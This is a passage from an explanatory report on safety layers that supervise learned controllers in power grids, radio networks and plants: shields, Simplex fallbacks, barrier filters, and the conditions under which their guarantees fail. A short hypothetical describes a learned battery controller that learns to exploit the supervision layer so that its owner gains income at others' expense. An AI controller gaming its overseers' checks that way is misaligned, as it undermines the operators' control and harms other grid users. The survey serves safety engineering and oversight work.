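The method's statistical guarantee covers only the conflicts that the layer tolerates. If future prediction errors resemble those in the calibration runs, at most 5% of conflict reports should lead the layer to tolerate a conflict that then breaks the limit. In the evaluation, the layer tolerated only 4.8% of conflicts and deferred or mitigated the rest. None of the tolerated conflicts broke the limit, but the bound would have held even if all of them had.

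### When the model of the network drifts

A layer can also test possible compromises on a *digital twin*, a simulated copy of the network that operators keep up to date with measurements. However, the twin may stop matching the network. *Twin-Fidelity-Aware Resolution of Direct xApp Conflicts in Open RAN* (Almohammedi, Balfaqih and colleagues, 2026) describes a layer that monitors the twin's errors and stops relying on the twin when the errors grow too large.

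Their simulation has seven cells and two fixed proposals for the central cell's transmit power, 10 and 46 dBm. The twin scores 21 settings between them by throughput minus a charge for power. After each step, the layer compares the predicted score with the measured one and updates a running error:

$$\varepsilon_t=0.7\,\varepsilon_{t-1}+0.3\,e_t$$

where $e_t$ is the latest error. Once $\varepsilon$ reaches 1, the layer switches to the setting with the best score it has measured so far. If the error jumps from 0 to 2 and stays there, the layer switches after two steps. An error that stays at 1.1 takes seven steps to trigger the switch, and one that stays at 0.9 never does.

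In the simulation, when the twin's assumption about the neighbouring cells' power was wrong by 10 dB, following the twin lost an average of 11.19 points compared with the best possible setting, while the monitored version lost 0.55. The setting that the monitored version switches to is only the one that scored best earlier, and it has no safety proof. The method assumes that the twin is accurate during an initial period and that the best setting changes slowly. Because the algorithm does not discard old scores, a setting that worked well at night could remain the fallback during the morning rush.

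Almohammedi and colleagues also review methods that act at other stages. PACIFISTA tests applications in a sandbox and uses the results to decide which may run together. Safety Copilot checks AI-generated commands against safety limits before they reach the network. It can also restore a previously verified configuration or hand control to a conservative rule-based controller. This makes it more like Simplex than a system that only settles disagreements would be.

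None of the three experiments described so far tests supervision of several controllers trained by reinforcement learning. Sultana and colleagues used formulas, Almohammedi and colleagues used fixed proposals, and the coverage application in Wadud and colleagues' simulation responds to a fixed signal threshold.

### Ericsson's shield for antenna control

Ericsson developed a shield for a learned controller that adjusts the tilt of base-station antennas. Tilting an antenna downwards can strengthen the signal near the base station but reduce coverage further away. A controller that tests different tilts on a live network could therefore leave customers with poor service while it learns.

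The operator writes limits on performance indicators, such as coverage and signal quality, in linear temporal logic. The shield then blocks tilts that could break them. As with the shields described earlier, this requires a finite model of the system, but nobody has a simple list of states and transitions for a real radio network. *Symbolic Reinforcement Learning for Safe RAN Control* (2021) builds the model from data:

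1. The system collects records of the network's state, the tilt action, the reward and the next state.
2. It divides the range of each state variable into intervals. Three indicators with ten intervals each, for example, give 1,000 abstract states.
3. It translates the operator's rule into an automaton and combines it with the learned model.
4. A model checker, a program that searches the possible sequences of states, looks for sequences that satisfy the rule.
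5. If it finds safe sequences, the shield blocks the unsafe actions. If it finds none, the system changes or relaxes the rule.

The model checker can prove that the permitted actions satisfy the rule in the learned model, but whether they satisfy it on the network depends on how accurate the model is. Suppose a certain tilt breaks the coverage limit once in every 100 attempts. There is a 37% chance that 100 independent records of that tilt contain no failure. A model that includes only observed transitions would then omit the failure, and the model checker would not block the tilt.

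The intervals can also hide differences between network states. If one interval spans 90% to 92% coverage, a tilt that is safe at 92% might push coverage below a 90% limit if it starts at 90.1%. New buildings or changes in traffic can also make the model outdated. Without further assumptions, a finite set of records cannot show that the model includes every transition that matters for safety, so the guarantee is not a hard guarantee.

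Relaxing the rule also weakens the guarantee. If no safe sequence keeps coverage above 95% and the system lowers the limit to 90%, the guarantee applies only to the 90% limit.

*A Safe Reinforcement Learning Architecture for Antenna Tilt Optimisation* (Aumayr, Feghhi et al., 2020) describes a separate Ericsson design that continuously compares learned agents with safe baseline controllers and uses the comparison to decide which tilt changes to make. The paper reports better performance than the baseline while keeping actions safe. This approach avoids writing temporal-logic rules, but its safety depends on the baselines and on how reliably the comparison predicts the effect of a change.

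### Supervisors that choose which agents act

Some supervisors coordinate learned controllers without checking individual actions. In *Multi-agent reinforcement learning for intent-based service assurance in cellular networks*, Perepu, Martins and colleagues (2022) trained agents to meet service targets for video calls, connections that need very low delay, and large numbers of simple connected devices. One group of agents adjusts the priority of each service's data packets, and the other adjusts each device's maximum bit rate.

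The researchers trained the groups separately and assumed that they never act at the same time. Every five steps, a supervisor uses two fixed rules to choose which group acts. If every device is already using its full permitted bit rate, the bit-rate limits may be holding back the service, so the bit-rate agents act. Otherwise, the priority agents act.

In an emulated network with two base stations and 12 devices, the researchers measured how far, on average, each service's performance was from its target. A smaller distance is better.

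| Service | Capacity | Priority agents only | Bit-rate agents only | Both, with the supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video calls | 20 Mbit/s | 1.49 | 0.97 | 0.25 |
| Low-delay connections | 20 Mbit/s | 1.27 | 1.68 | 0.85 |
| Simple devices | 20 Mbit/s | 1.49 | 2.27 | 1.09 |
| Video calls | 4 Mbit/s | 1.58 | 1.24 | 0.64 |
| Low-delay connections | 4 Mbit/s | 1.07 | 1.74 | 0.94 |
| Simple devices | 4 Mbit/s | 1.84 | 2.45 | 1.94 |

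The supervisor did better than either group of agents alone on five of the six results. The exception was the simple devices at low capacity, which did slightly better with the priority agents alone. The figures for the last two services must use a different scale from the one the researchers define, because packet loss is a share between 0 and 1 and cannot differ from its target by more than 1.

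At 4 Mbit/s, the network did not have enough capacity to meet all three services' targets, and none was met. When the researchers gave the low-delay service ten times the weight of video calls in the reward, it met its target and the other two services got worse. Coordination determined which services the shortage affected most, but could not remove the shortage.

The agents take their targets as inputs and train on randomly chosen ones, so they can follow a new target without retraining. In the test, they adapted when the video-quality target rose from 3.0 to 3.5 on a five-point scale. A supervisor could therefore direct trained agents by changing their targets. For example, when capacity is short, it could lower the video-quality target so that the low-delay service can meet its own.

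This kind of supervisor can be learned. Perepu and colleagues cite earlier work in which a reinforcement-learning agent coordinates other control functions, and they suggest extending their supervisor to hierarchical control across several parts of a network. A learned supervisor might divide capacity better than two fixed rules, because training can adjust its choices based on the services' combined performance. But training does not prove that the supervisor's goals are achievable or that the agents will stay within a limit while pursuing them.

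The delay between a choice and its effect adds to the risk. In the emulator, the researchers waited 40 seconds after a priority change to observe its effect. Five such steps take 200 seconds, so a poor choice could affect users for more than three minutes. An operator with strict limits would still need a layer that checks the agents' actions, whether the supervisor is learned or hand-written.

### Language models that adjust the limits

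In a *software-defined network*, a central computer installs the rules that switches use to forward traffic. In *Multi-Agent LLM Governance for Safe Two-Timescale Reinforcement Learning in SDN-IoT Defense*, Jamshidi, Shahabi and colleagues (2026) gave each switch a learned controller that defends connected devices against attacks. The controller can allow traffic, raise an alert, copy the traffic for inspection, limit its rate, drop it or quarantine it.

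The last three actions create work for the central computer, which must install new rules. If it can process 7 requests per step and four switches generate 2 each, its backlog grows by one request per step. New rules then take effect late, and attacks last longer.

A safety filter checks each proposed action against a shared set of limits and replaces any forbidden action with the closest permitted one. In one recorded example, the central computer had a backlog of 41 requests when a learned controller proposed dropping traffic. The filter limited the traffic's rate instead, and the backlog fell to 39.

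A language model, GPT-4o mini, periodically proposes changes to the limits. It has separate prompts for diagnosing recent problems, turning the diagnosis into a precise edit, designing stress tests, and approving or rejecting the result. The edits can change which actions the filter permits, the thresholds at which restrictions begin, the reward weights, and caps on how often switches can act. The model cannot choose a switch's action or edit the weights of the switch's neural network, but it does influence later training because the learned controllers respond to the changed rewards.

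For each edit, ordinary code then compares the old and new limits in the same stress tests. It rejects the edit if it breaks a hard limit or worsens detection, delay or the central computer's load by more than a set tolerance. If an edit fails or a model produces unusable output, the old limits stay in force.

Of 25 proposed edits, the system accepted 11 and rejected 14, including seven that broke hard limits. The accepted edits increased 95th-percentile response time by an average of 0.12 milliseconds, compared with 2.14 milliseconds for the rejected ones. This difference shows that the checks sorted the edits as intended, but it is not independent evidence of safety because the checks use response time to accept or reject edits.

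The accepted edits reduced the central computer's load by 27.3% and disruption to legitimate traffic by 5.9%. The 95th-percentile response time did not increase significantly and was 77.1 milliseconds. The detection score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.785, compared with 0.773 for the learned controllers alone. Jamshidi and colleagues observed no lasting oscillation or collapse of the central computer.

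The abstract gives larger improvements, including a 42.7% reduction in backlog peaks and a fall in severe overloads from 11.6% to 2.3% of episodes. These figures do not appear in the results section. The abstract's 9.1% improvement in detection is also much larger than the roughly 1.6% difference between 0.773 and 0.785.

The researchers ran the experiment on one workstation, with emulated switches and traffic. They do not prove that the central computer's backlog stays bounded, and they acknowledge that their stress tests cannot guarantee safety in other conditions. They leave a comparison with simple rules for adjusting the limits to future work, so it is unclear how much of the benefit depends on language models.

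### Approvals that depend on their assumptions

The methods above supervise particular parameters or groups of agents. In their September 2026 review, Belter and Głąbowski find no unified way to assure different control loops that share a changing network. For example, a digital twin can predict an action's effect, but something else must decide whether current conditions allow that action. That decision may also need to change after the supervision layer has approved the action.

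One proposal is to record the assumptions behind each approval and monitor whether they still hold. These could include that capacity is available, that the measurements are valid, and that no other controller is taking a conflicting action. If an assumption stops holding, the supervision layer rechecks the decision and may change, delay, reject or reverse it.

Suppose an energy application gets approval to switch off a cell at night because the neighbouring cell has enough spare capacity for its users. Ten minutes later, another application reserves that capacity for a new service. A layer that checks commands only when they arrive might approve both. If it also stored the condition behind the first approval, that the neighbour has spare capacity, the second command would trigger a new check before users lost service.

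The proposal depends on identifying the right assumptions. A neural network does not come with a list of the conditions under which its action is safe. Belter and Głąbowski suggest compiling one from known operating limits, a record of the situation at the time of the decision, methods for explaining neural networks, and observations of how the controller behaves. They leave open whether the list would be complete. If an assumption were missing, the layer would not monitor that condition, and a change in it could cause the same problem as an implicit conflict.

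The checks also have to finish in time. For an xApp that acts every 10 milliseconds, a thorough simulation may take too long, and a faster check may miss an interaction. When two decisions conflict, the layer must be able to rank them, even if one concerns radio coverage and the other the placement of software on servers. Belter and Głąbowski suggest considering how critical each service is, how urgent the decision is, how much harm it could cause and whether the operator can reverse it.

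The paper presents an initial architecture and formal model, but lists experimental evaluation as an open challenge. Experiments would need to measure how many outdated approvals the supervision layer catches, how often it interrupts harmless decisions, and whether it runs fast enough for a live network.

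## When do the guarantees fail?

Each guarantee in the earlier sections holds only under certain conditions. If one of those conditions is not met, a supervision layer can work as designed and still let the network violate its limits.

| Mechanism | Property guaranteed | What must be true | What happens if it is not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplex fallback | The state stays in the recoverable set | The network starts there, the layer has a correct bound on the change in one step, and the fallback always has a permitted action | The switch comes too late for the fallback to prevent a violation |
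| Backlog switch for queues | Every queue has a finite long-run average | The fallback is strongly stable under the real traffic, and the threshold is finite | Queues can grow without limit |
| Shield on a known model | The agents never break the rule | The model contains every transition that matters, and the layer can identify the current state | The mask can permit a harmful action |
| Local shields with promises | The global rule holds without messages between agents | Every agent keeps to its own mask | One agent can break the rule for all of them |
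| Safety filter | Every barrier function stays at zero or above | The start is safe, errors stay within known bounds, and the optimisation has a solution | The filter passes a harmful action or returns none |
| Slope-limited voltage controllers | Voltages settle | The grid responds to reactive power as assumed, and no inverter is at its maximum | Voltages can swing further at each step |
| Shield built from samples | With a stated confidence, the chance of breaking the rule stays below a chosen limit | The samples reflect how the live network behaves | The stated confidence no longer applies |

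### A model that leaves nothing out

The original proof for shields, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), implies that an agent can break the rule only after the system does something the model ruled out. Suppose a firmware update raises battery A's maximum output from 5 to 7 MW. If the shield's mask still lets A discharge alone on the 6 MW line, A can now overload the line.

A safety filter can tolerate model errors if they have a known bound. Beger, Chen and Hirche (2026), in *Where to Put Safety?*, derive how much. Let $\hat x_{k+1}$ be the predicted next state, $\bar w$ the largest possible error in that prediction, and $L_h$ the most that the barrier function $h$ can change per unit of error. With an up-to-date measurement, the system stays safe if every action satisfies

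$$h(\hat x_{k+1})\ \ge\ (1-\gamma)\,h(x_k)+L_h\bar w$$

where $\gamma$, a number above 0 and up to 1, sets how fast $h$ may fall. For the batteries, with $h=6-L$ and $\gamma=1$, a possible error of 0.5 MW means that the predicted total has to stay at or below 5.5 MW. If the error reaches 0.8 MW on a bad day, the line can carry 6.3 MW.

### Building a shield from samples

A designer who doesn't know the transition probabilities can estimate them from records. Treating the observed frequencies as exact is risky because, as with Ericsson's antenna model, the records may miss a rare failure. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) instead calculate a range for each probability and build the shield for the worst values in those ranges.

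Their rule allows the agent to fail with at most a chosen probability, which the shield treats as a budget. For each action, the shield divides the budget among the states that could follow. If the agent always picks a single action, the shield permits that action only if

$$\max_{P\in\mathcal P(s,a)}\ \sum_{s'}P(s')\,v(s')\ \le\ y$$

where $y$ is the current budget, $\mathcal P(s,a)$ contains all the probabilities that fit the ranges, and $v(s')$ is the budget for state $s'$. That budget has to cover at least the lowest risk the shield can guarantee from $s'$.

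Suppose the budget is 5% and an action has a 5% to 10% chance of leading to a state where the risk of an overload is at least 50%. Otherwise, the action leads to a state that the agent can certainly keep safe. The worst case is $10\%\times50\%=5\%$, so the shield permits the action. With fewer samples, the range might be 2% to 20%. The worst case would then be 10%, and the shield would block the same action.

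The soundness theorem guarantees that any policy the shield permits meets the safety requirement during and after training, provided every true probability lies within its range. This condition holds with probability at least $1-\psi\tau$, where $\psi$ is the number of transitions and $\tau$ is the chance of error allowed for each. A second theorem bounds the reward lost to the shield. This loss shrinks, under some further conditions, as more samples narrow the ranges.

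The number of samples can be large. With ten charge levels per battery, the 100 combined states and 4 joint actions of the earlier example allow up to 40,000 transitions. For 95% confidence overall, $\tau$ is 0.05/40,000. If an action has caused no failure in $n$ samples, the upper end of the range for failure is

$$1-(\tau/2)^{1/n}$$

Bringing this down to 0.1% takes about 14,300 samples of every joint action in every state, or 5.7 million in total. At one sample per five-minute step, collecting them would take 54 years, and the operator would have to try the dangerous actions too. The samples therefore have to come mainly from a simulator, as they did in the paper's tests. The confidence then applies to the live network only to the extent that the simulator matches it.

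Even a 0.1% risk of failure per step is too high for a network that never resets, because over the 288 five-minute steps in a day it adds up to a 25% chance of at least one failure. Continuous operation needs actions with a risk of exactly zero, which samples alone cannot establish. In their tests, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues assume either that the designer knows which transitions are possible, or that every possible transition has some minimum probability. If that minimum is 1%, about 1,420 identical outcomes are enough to rule out any other outcome at the same confidence.

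The tests covered small single-agent tasks, such as media streaming and Pacman, with 10 to 20,000 samples per state and action. The robust shields met the required safety level. Shields that treated the observed frequencies as exact often failed to meet it with small or moderate samples, although they often earned good rewards. With too few samples, the probability ranges were sometimes so wide that no robust shield existed. The researchers leave Markov games, which model several agents, to future work.

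### Why shielding can be exact or soft

Some authors describe shielding as a soft guarantee, while others prove that it is exact, because they are describing different kinds of shield. In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) show that the difference depends on whether the rule allows any risk. If it allows none and the model is correct, a classical shield makes every controller safe and never interferes with a controller that was already safe. For any permitted risk between 0 and 1, they prove that in some systems no shield can do both.

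Their counterexample also works for a power line. Suppose tomorrow will be hot or mild with equal probability, and the rule allows a 50% chance of an overload. A controller that would overload the line in only one kind of weather satisfies the rule, but one that would overload it in both breaks the rule. On a hot day, the shield has no information about what the controller would have done on a mild day. A shield that permits the overload in both kinds of weather is therefore unsafe, but one that blocks it in either kind interferes with a controller that satisfies the rule.

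Older probabilistic shields permit an action if it is not much riskier than the safest one available. This limits the risk of each action but not the total risk, and a 1% risk per step adds up to a 63% chance of failure over 100 steps. In one test, a simulated device had to serve requests before its battery ran out, and it was allowed to fail 1% of the time. An older probabilistic shield blocked nothing, and the agent failed 47.9% of the time. A new shield built from recorded behaviour kept the failure rate at 1% and allowed 79% of the agent's choices. A classical shield, by contrast, allowed 77% with no failures, so accepting some risk gave the agent very little extra freedom in this case.

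Heck and colleagues can also extend their shields during use, but only between episodes. If the shield changes after every step, the agent can exceed the permitted risk even though each version is safe. An operational network has no episodes, so this restriction causes the same difficulty as switching between contracts.

A zero-risk shield's guarantee is exact for its model, but if that model comes from samples, the guarantee holds only with the stated confidence.

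### Measurements that arrive late

Suppose the reading of the batteries' total output takes one step to reach the layer, and each battery can still change its output by 2 MW per step. The total may have risen by 4 MW since the reading, and it may rise by another 4 MW before the next decision. This 8 MW increase exceeds the line's 6 MW rating, so the worst-case test fails even when the reading is zero, and the learned controllers may never act.

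In general, if the reading $L$ is $d$ steps old and the total can rise by $r$ per step, the learned controllers may act only if

$$L+(d+1)\,r\le 6$$

Checking more often helps only if the readings also arrive sooner. With steps a quarter as long, the total can rise by 1 MW per step. If the reading is one short step old, the learned controllers may act when it is at most 4 MW. If the delay is unchanged, the reading is four short steps old, and they may act only when it is at most 1 MW.

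A central layer can do better if it records its own commands. It can calculate the present total by adding the changes it has ordered to the old reading, provided nothing else has changed the total. Only the next step is then uncertain, and with the original long steps the threshold returns to 2 MW, its value without a delay.

*Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues, 2023) builds this kind of memory into a shield. For a worst-case delay of $\delta$ steps, the shield stores the last $\delta$ actions and permits a new one only if it is safe in every state the system could have reached since the last observation. In the worst case, computation grows exponentially with $\delta$. For a simulated car approaching a pedestrian crossing, computing the shield took 0.8 seconds with no delay and 119 seconds with a delay of three half-second steps.

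The shielded car never broke the safety rule, but it braked earlier when the delay was longer. At a simulated junction, longer delays also made the shield switch on and off repeatedly, because the danger it allowed for often did not occur. On a power grid, such switching could cause voltage jumps like those in the microgrid test of Distributed Simplex.

Delay can also grow with the number of agents. Mikołajczyk, Rostkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Where Delay Compensation Belongs in a Decentralized Mean-Field-Game Swarm*, simulated drones that take turns on one radio channel, each with its own safety filter. At 5 milliseconds per turn, a full round of 100 drones takes half a second, and each drone gets a new reading of each neighbour only once per round. Groups of up to 100 drones never collided when the readings were current. With the delay, the longest round without collisions was 175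 milliseconds for 25 drones and 125 milliseconds for 100.

Predicting each neighbour's present position by assuming constant velocity raised these limits by a factor of 1.4 to 1.7. However, when the delay was short enough to be harmless, prediction errors added collisions. A wider safety margin caused more collisions in a bottleneck, perhaps because drones in a narrow gate could not all keep the larger distance. The drones followed a route plan calculated in advance, not learned controllers.

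The layer's location affects the delay too. Beger and colleagues compare a filter beside the equipment with barrier constraints in a remote controller, which has to predict the present state from old data. If errors add up without growing, $\gamma=0.5$, and the delay is known to be two steps, the remote controller tolerates at most a quarter of the disturbance that the local filter does. But the remote controller can plan ahead, so it can perform better.

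If messages sometimes fail to arrive, a designer may have to accept a probability of safety rather than a guarantee. *Safety Controller Synthesis for Stochastic Networked Systems under Communication Constraints* (2025) includes both delay and random losses in its barrier condition, and both affect the minimum probability of safety it can prove. *Time-Invariant Control Barrier Functions for Bounded STL Safety* (2026) claims certain safety under delays and clock errors by converting time limits into extra distance, but leaves speed bounds that vary over time to future work.

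When readings are incomplete, a shield has to track sets of possible states, as Yang and Yoshida's local shields do. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) notes that the number of these sets grows exponentially with the number of observations that look alike. Shields can still work where the computation is feasible. In the tests in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022), the shielded agents were the only ones that never broke the rule.

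### A safe start and devices that obey

Barrier proofs also need a safe start. If each step satisfies $h(x_{k+1})\ge(1-\gamma)h(x_k)$, then repeating the inequality, as *Predictive Control Barrier Functions for Discrete-Time Linear Systems with Unmodeled Delays* (2025) does, gives

$$h(x_k)\ \ge\ (1-\gamma)^k\,h(x_0)$$

The right-hand side is zero or more if $h(x_0)$ is. If the line already carries 8 MW, however, it is 2 MW over its limit and $h(x_0)=-2$. With $\gamma=0.5$, the condition then allows an overload of up to 1 MW after one step and 0.5 MW after two. The filter has to shrink the overload but does not have to remove it at once. A line can be overloaded like this immediately after the grid loses another line.

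The proofs by Beger and colleagues also assume that a permitted action exists in every state the system reaches. Conflicting limits or rounding can leave the system with none. In the pedestrian test, the shield occasionally had no permitted action because its model rounded positions and speeds. The car still broke no rules, but the proof did not apply at those moments.

The devices must then carry out the layer's commands. Suppose each battery supplies 3 MW and B's inverter sticks at that output. The fallback can now reduce the total by only 2 MW per step instead of 4, and it cannot bring the total below 3 MW. If the line's rating falls to 2 MW, the fallback cannot prevent an overload. The layer can detect the fault by comparing commands with measured outputs, but it then needs a new recoverable set in which B's output is fixed at 3 MW.

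### Agents outside the layer

A customer might connect a third battery, C, that the layer does not control. If C can discharge up to 5 MW and the layer cannot measure its output, A and B may discharge only 1 MW between them. If the layer reads C's current output as 1 MW, and C can add at most 2 MW per step, A and B may discharge 3 MW between them.

If C has a learned controller, it could learn to exploit this arrangement. Whenever C discharges 5 MW, the layer reduces A and B to 1 MW, so C never encounters the overload it would otherwise cause. The line stays within its rating, but C's owner receives most of the income.

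In *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game*, a RAND working paper that has not been formally peer reviewed, Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues (2025) simulated a power grid on which some operators have AI. The operators are power producers, which choose how much to generate, and companies that buy power for groups of customers, which choose how much to take. Each operator picks an option at random, with better options more likely. Operators with AI can pick from the full range, while the others can pick only options close to their current one. The researchers ran each set-up 50 times, with 1,000 rounds per run, and measured the operators' combined benefit, less a penalty for any mismatch between supply and demand.

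With a few AI operators of each type (the paper gives the number as three in one place and six in another), the grid quickly reached its best performance and stayed close to it. As the number of AI operators grew, more runs settled into a much worse equilibrium. An AI operator occasionally made a large, inefficient change, and the next operators often could not compensate for it. Non-AI operators made mistakes small enough for others to correct.

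Only the wider choice of options caused this decline in performance. Performance stayed stable when AI let operators act more often, lose their connection less often or choose the best option more reliably. Performance also declined in some runs when the researchers reproduced an earlier model in which every operator had the full range of options, so the cause appears to be the size of the possible changes rather than AI itself.

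Restricting the AI operators to small changes prevented the slip, much as a supervision layer with a ramp limit would. The final score was then stable but about 65 times as negative as with a few unrestricted AI operators. The simulation did not include reinforcement learning, overloaded lines or cascading failures, so its results only justify testing mixed groups of controllers on a realistic grid.

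### Fallbacks and layers that act together

A fallback that is safe for one agent may be unsafe when many agents use it at once. Suppose 50 batteries across a region each supply 4 MW, and their fallback is to go idle. A fault in a shared price signal makes all 50 learned controllers propose dangerous actions. Each supervision layer correctly idles its battery, and the grid loses 200 MW within moments. The frequency drops, which may push other devices towards their limits and trigger their supervision layers too. Controllers trained on the same data are especially likely to make the same mistake at the same time.

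The Distributed Simplex proof covers every agent being in fallback at the same time, but only for the limits in its barrier functions. A designer would have to add the region's total supply to those limits. The batteries could also reduce their output gradually or in groups, but a slower fallback needs more warning. If the rating of the line shared by A and B falls from 6 to 4 MW while it is full, two batteries can remove the overload in one step if each can shed 2 MW per step, but they need two steps if each can shed only 0.5 MW.

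Layers can also work against each other. Suppose batteries supply 9 MW through a line with a 6 MW limit, and the site and the grid operator each run a layer that corrects the total to 6 MW. Both layers use the same reading and order a cut of 3 MW, so the total falls to 3 MW. Each then restores 3 MW to use the spare capacity, which returns the total to 9 MW. Either layer alone would have settled at 6 MW, but together they overload the line at every second step.

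One way to avoid this is to let a single layer make the final decision. Beger and colleagues do this by combining their two designs. The remote controller plans ahead with softened barrier constraints, and the local filter makes the final correction using fresh measurements. The remote controller also leaves part of the equipment's range unused so that the filter has room for corrections.

### False measurements

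A faulty sensor or an attacker who falsifies readings can make the layer approve a harmful action even when no controller has been compromised. If the line has a 6 MW limit and carries 7 MW but the meter reports 5 MW, the layer calculates 1 MW of unused capacity. A safety margin protects against measurement errors up to a known size, but an attacker can falsify readings by more than that.

Operators can authenticate messages and compare readings that should agree. If the batteries report 3.5 MW each while the line meter reads 5 MW, at least one reading is wrong. With three independent meters on the line, the layer can use the middle value, which lies between two correct readings if only one meter gives a false reading. Neither comparing readings nor using the middle value helps if the attacker controls enough meters to make the false readings consistent.

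If every layer switches to its fallback whenever readings disagree, an attacker who cannot cause an overload might still idle all 50 batteries at once. A layer could instead briefly hold the last trusted output, or reduce it slowly while checking other meters. As a last defence, a separate relay can measure the current itself and disconnect an overloaded line, although this also cuts off the power the line was carrying.

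## Where do learning controllers run live, and who can overrule them?

In October 2025, the Japanese automation company Yokogawa announced that several reinforcement-learning agents were directly controlling part of Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia (Yokogawa, 2025). That part of the plant washes acidic gases out of natural gas with an amine solution, then heats the solution with steam for reuse.

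Yokogawa built a simulator of the plant, trained the agents in it and evaluated their reliability. It then introduced them in three phases, section by section, until they controlled the unit's core process. The agents operate through the plant's existing control system, so its safety functions still apply. According to Engineer Live's *AI agency*, these include *interlocks*, fixed rules that stop equipment or block a command when a measurement leaves its permitted range. An interlock might close a valve when the pressure is too high, whichever controller opened it.

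Yokogawa reports that the unit uses 10% to 15% less amine and steam and about 5% less power. These are the companies' own initial figures, and a detailed evaluation is still under way. Operators also intervene manually much less often than before. Yokogawa does not report how often the safety functions overruled the agents, which would better show how much the plant relies on those functions.

Fadhili is a plant rather than a network. One company owns the equipment, and outsiders cannot connect a new battery to it or install a competing application.

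### An earlier design at Google

By 2018, Google had given an AI system direct control of cooling in several data centres. Every five minutes, the system reads thousands of sensors, uses neural networks to predict how possible actions would affect energy use, and picks the actions that should use the least energy within a set of safety limits. Gamble and Gao (2018), who describe the system in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, do not call the method reinforcement learning.

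The system discards low-confidence actions and checks the rest against limits the operators wrote. The data centre's local control system then checks the chosen actions against its own limits before carrying them out. If the AI system still breaks a limit, control passes automatically to a neutral state. Operators can also return to the ordinary rules at any time. The design combines checks on individual actions, as in a shield, with a Simplex-style fallback.

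Google reported energy efficiency 12% better than the historical baseline at launch and about 30% better nine months later. Gamble and Gao acknowledge that they gave up some savings by keeping the system within a narrow operating range.

### What about grids, mobile networks and traffic signals?

Verdantix's *Market Insight* finds that AI adoption in the power sector is growing in forecasting and planning but remains limited in real-time autonomous control because of security, regulatory and operational risks. In December 2025, the UK government's *Review of AI deployment in the electricity networks* still described autonomous grids as a "prospect".

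None of the grid and telecom experiments described earlier put several learned controllers on a network that serves the public, and neither Fadhili nor Google's cooling system is an example of this. A company might run such controllers without publishing the details.

### Hardware that overrules any controller

Power grids already have devices that can overrule every controller. A *protection relay* measures the current or voltage at one point and opens a circuit breaker if the reading is dangerous, whether the problem was caused by a learned controller, an engineer's rule or a fallen tree.

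Many relays wait longer for a small overload than for a large one. On one standard curve, the waiting time in seconds is

$$t=T\cdot\frac{0.14}{(I/I_s)^{0.02}-1}$$

where $I$ is the current, $I_s$ is the current at which the relay starts timing, and the engineer chooses the multiplier $T$. Suppose the relay on the two batteries' line has $T=1$ and starts timing just above 6 MW, and the voltage is constant, so current is proportional to power. If both batteries discharge 5 MW, the relay disconnects the line after about 14 seconds. At 6.3 MW, it waits about 2 minutes and 23 seconds. For a short circuit, relays usually have a separate setting that trips without a deliberate delay.

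A supervision layer can use those 14 seconds to bring the batteries down to 6 MW. If it fails, the relay protects the line but cuts off all 10 MW, which can start a cascade. *NESO's North Hyde report*, from the UK government, attributes the blackout in Spain and Portugal to cascading events and voltage-control problems, not to a single failure. Each disconnection can protect its own device but make conditions worse elsewhere.

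Traffic signals in the United States have a similar safeguard. A *conflict monitor* in the roadside cabinet measures the voltages that power the lamps and compares them with a stored list of the movements that may have a green light together. If two conflicting movements get a green, the monitor disconnects the signal controller within about half a second and sets the lights flashing until someone resets the monitor.

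The monitor checks the lamps rather than the controller's commands, so it also catches a wiring fault that turns on the wrong light. But it has no rule about queues. If a learned controller keeps one road green for an hour while the queue on the other road grows, the monitor detects no conflict. Flashing lights can lengthen queues too, because drivers have to take turns.

These devices work as a last defence only if they do not fail for the same reason as the controller. Suppose a controller causes one dangerous overload a year, and the relay fails to respond once in every 100 overloads. If the failures are independent, the line goes unprotected about once a century. Now suppose that one overload in ten comes from a false meter reading that the relay also uses. The line then goes unprotected about

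$$0.1\times1+0.9\times0.01=0.109$$

times a year, or once every nine years. The relay's hardware is just as reliable as before.

A relay with its own sensor can still lose its independence if someone can change its settings through the computer that runs the controllers. Neither Yokogawa nor Engineer Live reports whether Fadhili's interlocks have their own sensors and hardware, so their independence is hard to judge from outside.

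### Can an operator act in time?

Suppose an operator needs two minutes to notice an alarm, work out its cause, choose a response and carry it out. The table compares those two minutes with how fast some faults develop, using the report's earlier examples and a few invented numbers.

| Fault | Time before harm or disconnection | Can the operator act in time? |
|---|---|---|
| Voltage rising steadily in the solar microgrid test | About 10 milliseconds after the layer's switch | No |
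| Two conflicting green lights | Possibly less than a second | No |
| A base station receives 10 packets per millisecond more than it sends, with room for 100,000 | 10 seconds | No |
| The two batteries load their line to 10 MW | 14 seconds | No |
| The two batteries load their line to 6.3 MW | 2 minutes 23 seconds | Just |
| A turning lane with room for 30 cars gains 5 a minute | 6 minutes | Yes |

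In 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight other agencies, representing seven countries in all, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which covers the systems that control physical equipment. It warns that when AI directly influences control, problems can escalate before operators notice them, and it advises owners to limit active AI control without a human in the loop.

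A human cannot approve each voltage control action without making the controller too slow to be useful. An owner who follows the advice strictly could not use learned controllers for such tasks. Alternatively, operators could set the limits and decide when the learned controllers may run, while an automatic layer checks each action. CISA suggests safety thresholds and readings from alternative sensors as points at which a human can step in.

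The number of agents also affects whether an operator can approve every decision. If 50 batteries each make a decision every five minutes, the operator has six seconds for each one. Google's operators found that carrying out recommendations from an earlier system, which could only recommend actions, took too much effort, so they asked for automatic control.

Automation can also make the operator a weaker safeguard. CISA warns that false alarms distract operators, and that people who rely on AI may overlook problems it fails to detect and lose the skill of running equipment manually. If Fadhili's operators now intervene much less often, they also get less practice, although regular drills could make up for this.

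Stopping several controllers is harder than stopping one. An operator who switches off only battery A's learned controller may leave battery B's controller in a situation it never encountered in training. A single command that stops all the agents avoids this, but the fallback then has to be safe when they all use it at once.

### Which rules require an override, and which require evidence?

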